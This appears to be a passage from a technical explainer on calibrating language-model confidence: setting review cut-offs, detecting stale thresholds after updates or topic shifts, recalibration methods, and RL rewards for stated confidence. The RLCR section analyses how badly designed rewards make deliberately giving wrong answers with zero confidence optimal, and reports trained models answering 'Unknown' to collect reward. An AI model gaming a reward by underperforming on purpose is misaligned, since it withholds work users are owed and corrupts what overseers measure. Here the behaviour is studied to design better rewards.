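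With ten candidates, this raised Qwen2.5 72B's success rate on TL;DR from 72.6% to 95.8% and its coverage from 50% to 64%. The combined guarantee also assumes that a larger lead does not make the favourite less likely to be on the shortlist, an assumption Li and colleagues state and test. Without it, the 10% limit on missing the favourite holds across all cases combined but may not hold for the accepted ones.

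Some of their published figures contradict each other, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. For Llama 3 8B on Chatbot Arena, the one-stage method reportedly averaged 74% agreement with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet reached 81% in 47.6% of runs. With that average and standard deviation, at most about 13% of runs could have reached 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### After a model update

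Even a correctly chosen cut-off applies only to the model that produced the labelled answers. Suppose an update sharpens the probabilities on two-option questions by an exponent of 2.5 and changes nothing else. An answer with a probability of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, and its new odds are

$$4^{2.5} = 32, \qquad \frac{32}{33} \approx 0.97$$

A cut-off of 0.97 on the new model therefore accepts the same answers as 0.80 did on the old one. If the developer leaves the cut-off at 0.80, it will accept any answer to which the old model gave odds of at least $4^{1/2.5} \approx 1.74$, or a probability of at least about 0.635.

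Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers had a probability above 0.80 before the update, and 10% of those were wrong. Another 200 had a probability between 0.635 and 0.80, and 28% of those were wrong. After the update, the old cut-off accepts all 700, so coverage rises from 50% to 70% and the error rate rises from 10% to about 15%. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this problem, because no answer has become worse and accuracy on the full set is the same.

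If the update preserves the order of the answers by confidence, the developer can move the cut-off without new labels. They run both versions on the same questions and choose a new cut-off that the same share of answers reaches as before. In this example, 500 of the 1,000 answers must reach it, so the new cut-off is 0.97. For questions with more than two options, this method is only approximate even if the update only sharpens the probabilities, because sharpening can change the order of the top probabilities across questions.

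Real updates also change which answers the model gives and how it ranks them. In the RLVR model whose confidence before reasoning ranked problems worse than chance, a threshold set to accept the same share of problems as before would have kept the ones the model was more likely to get wrong. Comparing how the old and new confidence values order the same questions gives an early warning without labels, but labels are needed to tell whether the new order is better or worse.

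If the old questions still represent current use, people need to label only the new model's answers that differ from the old model's. The unchanged answers keep their labels. The developer then repeats the whole procedure with the new confidence values. Until that is done, the old model can stay in service, or people can review all the new model's answers. This requires a fixed model version, because otherwise the provider may replace the model without changing its name.

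### New questions and tied values

A cut-off can become invalid even if the model doesn't change. Suppose 80% of a company's accepted answers are about billing, with a 2% error rate, and 20% are about contracts, with a 12% error rate. The overall error rate is 4%. If answers about contracts grow to half of those accepted, the overall rate rises to 7%, even though the error rate for each type is unchanged.

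The statistical guarantees exclude this case by assuming that the labelled and future questions are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Li and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method and say that new topics or reworded prompts could make it fail. If the developer knows the new proportions, they can reweight the old error rates, as in the 7% above. A separate cut-off for each type of question is more robust, but each cut-off needs its own labels. With two types and a 5% limit, each type needs at least 59 labelled accepted answers.

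Tied confidence values are a different problem, because a cut-off must accept all the tied answers or none. Ties are common when confidence comes from a five-point rating or from agreement among ten samples. If 40% of answers have the highest possible value and 7% of these are wrong, no cut-off on that value can meet a 5% limit. To meet a review budget, the developer can choose among the tied answers at random, but their expected error rate remains 7%. Only a second signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as the logit margin, can lower it.

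Li and colleagues' proof requires a fixed rule for breaking ties in the ranking. The developer should use the same rule on the labelled answers and after deployment, and the rule must not depend on the labels. If a file lists the correct answers first, a sort that keeps tied rows in their original order will make the cut-off look better than it is.

### Signs of a stale cut-off

Changes in coverage are the easiest to notice, because measuring coverage requires no labels. At a cut-off of 0.97, 40% of the 500 answers in the first table passed. In a later week with 1,000 answers, a share below 34% or above 46% would be unlikely to arise by chance. A sudden rise, especially with many values near 1, suggests that an update has sharpened the probabilities. A fall may mean that users are asking harder or unfamiliar questions.

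A cut-off can stop working even while coverage stays stable. In the example with billing and contracts, the error rate among accepted answers could rise from 4% to 7% with no change in the share accepted. Detecting this requires regular checks of randomly chosen accepted answers. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 contains ten or more errors less than 3% of the time, so such a result is good reason to set the cut-off again. But if the error rate has doubled to 10%, a single sample has that many errors only about 55% of the time. Smaller increases take several rounds of checks to detect.

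Many companies label only rejected answers, because only those go to reviewers. These labels cannot reveal errors among the accepted answers. If a company also labels a random sample of accepted answers, it can compare the two groups to check whether the ranking still works. If rejected answers are right about as often as accepted ones, the confidence value no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and moving the cut-off will not help.

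## When a probability is needed, and how far it can be restored

A developer needs only a ranking and some labelled answers to decide which answers go to a human reviewer, so the advice to use confidence only for ranking works well there. The advice is too strict when mistakes are more serious in some cases than in others, or when a system has to compare answers from different models, because the developer then needs the probability that each answer is right. Several methods can restore these probabilities during or after training, but how well they work depends on the data.

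### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and declining scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - c(1-p)$, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains ($c = 1$), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 when $c = 3$ and to 0.95 when $c = 19$. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal for scoring quizzes that uses the same rule in reverse. The examiner announces a threshold $t$ and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer.

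If $c$ is the same for every question, the developer can choose a cut-off without reading the confidence value as a probability. In the previous section's set of 500 labelled answers, the successive groups of 100, from highest confidence to lowest, contained 1, 3, 8, 18 and 45 errors. With $c = 9$, a group is worth accepting only if fewer than 10% of its answers are wrong, so the developer accepts the first three. These 300 answers earn 288 − 9 × 12 = 180 points. Adding the fourth group would lower the total to 100, even though the error rate among all 400 answers would be only 7.5%. The 10% limit therefore applies to the answers near the cut-off rather than to the average of all accepted answers.

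A single cut-off fails when the penalty for a mistake varies. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and an assistant is 95% likely to be right about a drug dose, where a mistake loses 99 points, and 70% likely to be right about a film title, where a mistake loses 1. The expected scores are −4.0 for the dose and +0.4 for the film title. The assistant should give the film title and leave the dose to a person, even though it is more confident about the dose. With two or three penalty levels, the developer can use the same labelled answers to set a separate cut-off for each. With many levels, setting the cut-offs amounts to estimating the accuracy at every confidence value, which is recalibration.

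Comparing confidence values across models raises a similar problem. If answers that one model marks 0.99 are right 80% of the time, and answers that another marks 0.90 are right 90% of the time, choosing the answer with the higher value selects the one less likely to be right. This can happen even if each model ranks its own answers perfectly.

### Repairs after training

The table compares four ways to repair the confidence values of a finished model.

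| Method | Data needed | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | A modest number of labelled answers | Can reorder top probabilities if there are more than two options |
| Isotonic regression | More labelled answers, spread over the confidence scale | Reverses no pair but can create ties |
| Adaptive Temperature Scaling | Ordinary instruction data and access to the model's internal states | Can reorder answers to different questions |
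| Base model as reference | Unlabelled questions and both versions of the model | Depends on how the developer uses it |

Fitting a single temperature needs the least data because it is only one number. Developers usually choose the value that minimizes log loss on labelled answers. For Anthropic's early RLHF models, $T = 2.5$ largely repaired calibration on three tests, but a single temperature cannot help much if some kinds of question need a much higher temperature than others.

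Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing relationship between confidence and accuracy, but the reliability of each step depends on how many answers are on it. If 80 of the 100 answers on a step are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. The top of the scale needs particular care because if the 30 most confident answers in the sample are all right, the fitted probability is exactly 1. An error rate of 9% would still produce 30 right answers in a row about 6% of the time, and answers with that error rate should not pass when $c = 19$.

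**Adaptive Temperature Scaling** (ATS) chooses a new temperature for every token. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that reads the model's last hidden state, its internal summary of the text so far, and computes a factor that multiplies all the logits. The network was trained on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions with answers. The loss favoured a high probability for the model's top token when it matched the one in the data, and pushed the probabilities towards being equal when it did not.

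This loss has a weight $\alpha$ for the second case and $1-\alpha$ for the first. If the probabilities could vary freely and the top token matched the data with probability $p$, the best probability for it would be approximately

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,p}{(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha(1-p)}$$

With equal weights this is $p$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a true chance of 0.70 becomes 0.61, which fits the researchers' observation that higher weights eventually made the model underconfident. The table gives the ECE in their main tests.

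| Model and test | No repair | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
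| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The single temperature would probably do better in practice than it does here. The researchers fitted it to the same instruction data, in which most tokens are ordinary prose and few state an answer. A developer with labelled answers to the intended questions would fit it to those instead. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of ATS when no such labels exist, and even that may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ partly from results on MMLU and TriviaQA.

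ATS never changes which token ranks first at a given position, but it can change how answers to different questions rank against each other. Xie, Chen and colleagues report Brier scores instead of AUROC. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, the ECE was almost the same with one temperature and with ATS, but the Brier score was worse with ATS (0.200 against 0.185). Accuracy was equal and calibration was similar, so the most likely explanation is that ATS made the ranking worse, separating right answers from wrong ones less well. On TruthfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model had a Brier score of 0.264 after ATS, worse than the 0.218 it would have scored if every answer had been given a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, 0.322.

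If a developer has no labels but has both the base and chat versions of a model, the base model can serve as a reference. The developer gives both versions the same questions and chooses the temperature at which the chat model's average confidence matches the base model's. This works only if the base model is calibrated, and the evidence for that comes mainly from large models choosing among lettered options. If post-training also made the model more accurate, as it often does, the chat model's adjusted confidence will be somewhat too low.

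When the two versions choose different answers, the base model's confidence refers to an answer the chat model did not give. The developer can fit the temperature using only the questions where the two versions agree, but then has to assume that it also suits the rest. Replacing the chat model's confidence with the base model's probability for the chat model's answer produces a new ranking, and the developer needs labels to tell whether it is better or worse.

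### Correcting the reward model

Leng's two methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, address the bias of reward models towards high stated confidence. Neither needs to know which answers are correct.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses that people had compared and made two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They trained the reward model to rate the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy for the response people preferred, and below it for the other response. They then ran PPO as usual with the retrained reward model.

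PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its output. It removes the stated confidence from the response before scoring it, then compares the score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.4 if it stated 0.3. The signs reverse for a response one point below average.

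This reward is linear in $s$, so it is not a proper scoring rule. The best stated confidence is 1 for a response whose expected score is above average and 0 for one whose expected score is below. The reward gives the model no incentive to state 0.7 when it is right 70% of the time. PPO-M has a similar weakness, because its training pairs only contrast high scores with low ones. The table averages the results for Llama3-8B over six datasets on which the model answered without reasoning first.

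| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Both methods lowered the ECE on all six datasets compared with ordinary PPO. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.121 with PPO-M and to 0.046 with PPO-C. But the ranking hardly changed. PPO-M improved the AUROC on three datasets and PPO-C on four, although Leng and colleagues describe it as consistently higher. The methods mostly lowered the model's stated confidence in general, without making that confidence much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

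### Rewarding honest confidence

With correctness labels, a developer can reward the stated confidence directly. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If the model states a confidence of $q$, it receives $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

This reward is closely related to the cost rule. Suppose a model plays the quiz at every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence is above $t$. Weighting each threshold by $2(1-t)$ and adding up the scores gives

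$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

for right and wrong answers. These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Training with them is therefore equivalent to preparing the model for many different costs at once, which is the situation in which a user needs a probability. Tan and colleagues prove a more general result, that any non-negative weighting of the thresholds gives a reward under which the true probability is an optimal confidence to state.

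The point for a right answer is essential. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected RLCR reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so becoming more accurate always raises the reward. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, and a model can get the maximum of 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. If the point is kept but the penalty is doubled, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $0 < p < 1/2$, so deliberately failing again gives a higher reward.

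Tan and colleagues tested this prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
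| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some models trained with such rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

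Rewards with the same theoretical optimum can lead to different errors in practice. Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards that differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Those that penalized overconfidence more lightly generally produced more overconfident models, in nearly all combinations of model and dataset.

### Separating the answer from the confidence

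Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR still sacrifices accuracy because one reward updates both the reasoning and the confidence. They show that, under certain assumptions, the update that most improves an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves its calibration. This does not contradict the proof about the best possible reward, which concerns where training should end, not the path it takes.

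Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model state its confidence after the answer and rewards the two separately. The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer tokens. A second reward affects only the confidence tokens and increases as the stated confidence gets closer to a target. The target is a weighted average of the answer's correctness, 0 or 1, and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. If five of the eight are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one.

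The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B. All versions except the original had further training on the same problems.

| Version | Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

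DCPO kept the accuracy of GRPO and had slightly lower calibration error than RLCR. When the researchers removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. DCPO also ranked answers better than RLCR on the largest test, MATH-500, with an AUROC of 0.861 compared with RLCR's 0.782.

How much RLCR reduces accuracy is less certain. It scores 3.9 points below GRPO without stated confidence, but only 0.9 below GRPO with stated confidence. More than half of DCPO's 4.3-point lead over RLCR comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each. Tan and colleagues used the same reward without dividing rewards by their standard deviation, and found little loss of accuracy on most of their datasets. Ma and colleagues include that division in their description of GRPO, and it can produce overconfidence even with a proper scoring rule. If they also used it for RLCR, it may explain why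 the RLCR model's stated confidence moved to the extremes.

DCPO also has a theoretical weakness, because its confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which Tan and colleagues note is not a proper scoring rule. In the example with five right answers out of eight, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would maximize its expected reward by stating 0.81, the more common target, although its chance of being right is only 0.625. Using only the share of right answers as the target would remove this error, but the model would have no reason to distinguish between attempts at the same problem. In the experiments, this change raised the ECE to 0.209.

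### Fine-tuning a finished model

A developer can also restore a model's calibration after reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it again. Xiao, Hou and colleagues, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which a model favours one response over another more strongly than people do. On multiple-choice questions, the model strongly prefers one answer letter, whether or not it is right. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model further on questions and answers, and a second version adds the ECE to the training loss.

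They distinguish a calibratable regime, where fine-tuning can bring the ECE to zero without lowering accuracy, from a non-calibratable regime, where any further gain in calibration lowers accuracy. They place preference-trained models in the first and models that have been fine-tuned too much in the second.

Calibrating a model can require losing accuracy only when the same probabilities must both determine the answer and serve as calibrated confidence for the options. Otherwise, reporting the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer brings the ECE to zero without changing any answer. The claim that some models cannot be calibrated without losing accuracy therefore gives no reason to expect a separate recalibration function to lower accuracy.

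Xie, Liu and Yao also tried supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the same data as for GRPO and DPO. For classification, they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
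|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved both calibration and ranking. GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE, although the paper's summary describes them as making confidence less reliable. GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged. Only DPO made the ranking worse on average, most on GSM8K, where the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

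The training data included the question "Is this answer correct?", so training scored the model's judgments of answers with log loss, a proper scoring rule. The result therefore does not show that ordinary supervised fine-tuning calibrates a model, and it does not contradict the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The researchers tested the model on the same seven tasks they trained it on, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

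For open questions, they trained the model on its own correct solutions instead of the dataset's, which protected its existing abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the dataset's solutions lowered it to 83.1%. However, accuracy on TriviaQA without supporting documents fell from 54.2% to 52.5%.

In a retrieval experiment, most of the benefit of the better probabilities was that the confidence threshold now controlled how often the system looked up documents. The system first answered a TriviaQA question from memory and looked up documents only if its confidence was below the threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because most confidence values lay near 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%. At similar shares, the two models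 gained almost the same accuracy from lookups: 7.9 points for the starting model with lookups on 21.5% of questions, and 8.3 points for the fine-tuned model with lookups on 19.4%.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest repair is to ask the model to state its confidence, which needs no training. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table gives the ECE for sampled agreement, then for stated confidence with one guess, and then for stated confidence with four guesses and a probability for each.

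| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
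| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons with one guess and in 14 of the 15 with four guesses. Tian and colleagues suggest that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence, as it does in people. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

The advantage was much smaller for ranking. With four guesses, stated confidence had better selective accuracy in only 8 of the 15 comparisons, and for Claude 1 it was worse on all three datasets. The tests did not include the models' actual token probabilities.

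More recent results are less favourable to stated confidence without special training. In the original Qwen3-8B, Ma and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.609 for stated confidence and 0.796 for token probabilities. After GRPO, these fell to 0.532 and 0.749. Stated confidence also had the higher ECE in both versions. This fits evidence that other recent models give nearly every answer the highest rating. But these are mostly small open models tested on different tasks, so the results do not show that the 2023 findings about large closed models were wrong.

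Training can make stated confidence informative again, even for tasks with many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step, how likely it was to complete the whole task. On recorded attempts at household tasks, text games and online shopping, the AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In live household tasks, rewards for calibration lowered the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate.

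Much of that ranking was available without asking the agent for its confidence. On the recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86, and it did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The trained confidence kept some of its signal after Hathidara removed the effect of both, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81. In the live tests, the agent learned mainly to recognize which tasks it would fail. It was less able to distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

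### Calibration as a standard measurement

Users could judge these repairs more easily if developers published the calibration of their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They argue that calibration should be a primary evaluation criterion. They want every benchmark score to come with a calibration score, leaderboards to include a column for it, and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method. Most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so developers would only have to record a confidence value as well.

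Their strongest case is a system in which one model's output goes directly to another component, which must decide whether to act, ask or stop. A ranking is not enough there because the actions have different costs and the confidence values may come from different models.

Some of their other arguments support measuring the ranking instead. They compare two models that are each right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence flags the errors. But flagging errors depends on the ranking, and a calibrated model can still rank its answers poorly. Selecting training examples by confidence also requires only a ranking. There is a good case for publishing calibration, but users need an AUROC as well as an ECE. A good score on a public benchmark also would not show that the same confidence values are accurate for a company's own questions.

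### Reading a recalibrated score as a probability

A user can read a recalibrated 0.80 as an 80% chance that the answer is correct if the developer fitted the recalibration to labelled answers from the same model version, prompt and mix of questions, then checked it on separate labelled answers. Enough of the labelled answers must also have scores near 0.80, because the average error can be low even when the error near 0.80 is large.

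Even then, the number describes a group of answers. Suppose two thirds of the answers with a score of 0.80 are to short questions, and 90% of those answers are right. The other third are to long questions, and 60% of those are right. Overall, 80% are right, so the score is calibrated. With $c = 3$, accepting all of them gains an average of 0.2 points per answer. A user who can see the length of the question should accept only the answers to short questions, which gain 0.6 points each on average, because the answers to long questions lose 0.6.

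If two thirds of these questions become long, only 70% of the answers with a score of 0.80 are right, and accepting all of them loses 0.2 points per answer. Recalibrating each type of question separately would still work after this shift, but not after a change in accuracy within a type.

A new model version, prompt or confidence measure also requires a new check. The developer can add up the chances of error implied by the scores and compare the total with the number of errors that people find. If 200 answers have recalibrated scores of about 0.95, roughly 10 should be wrong. Finding 20 errors would be very unlikely if the scores were still accurate. In that case, the developer should stop using the scores as probabilities until a new labelled sample is ready.
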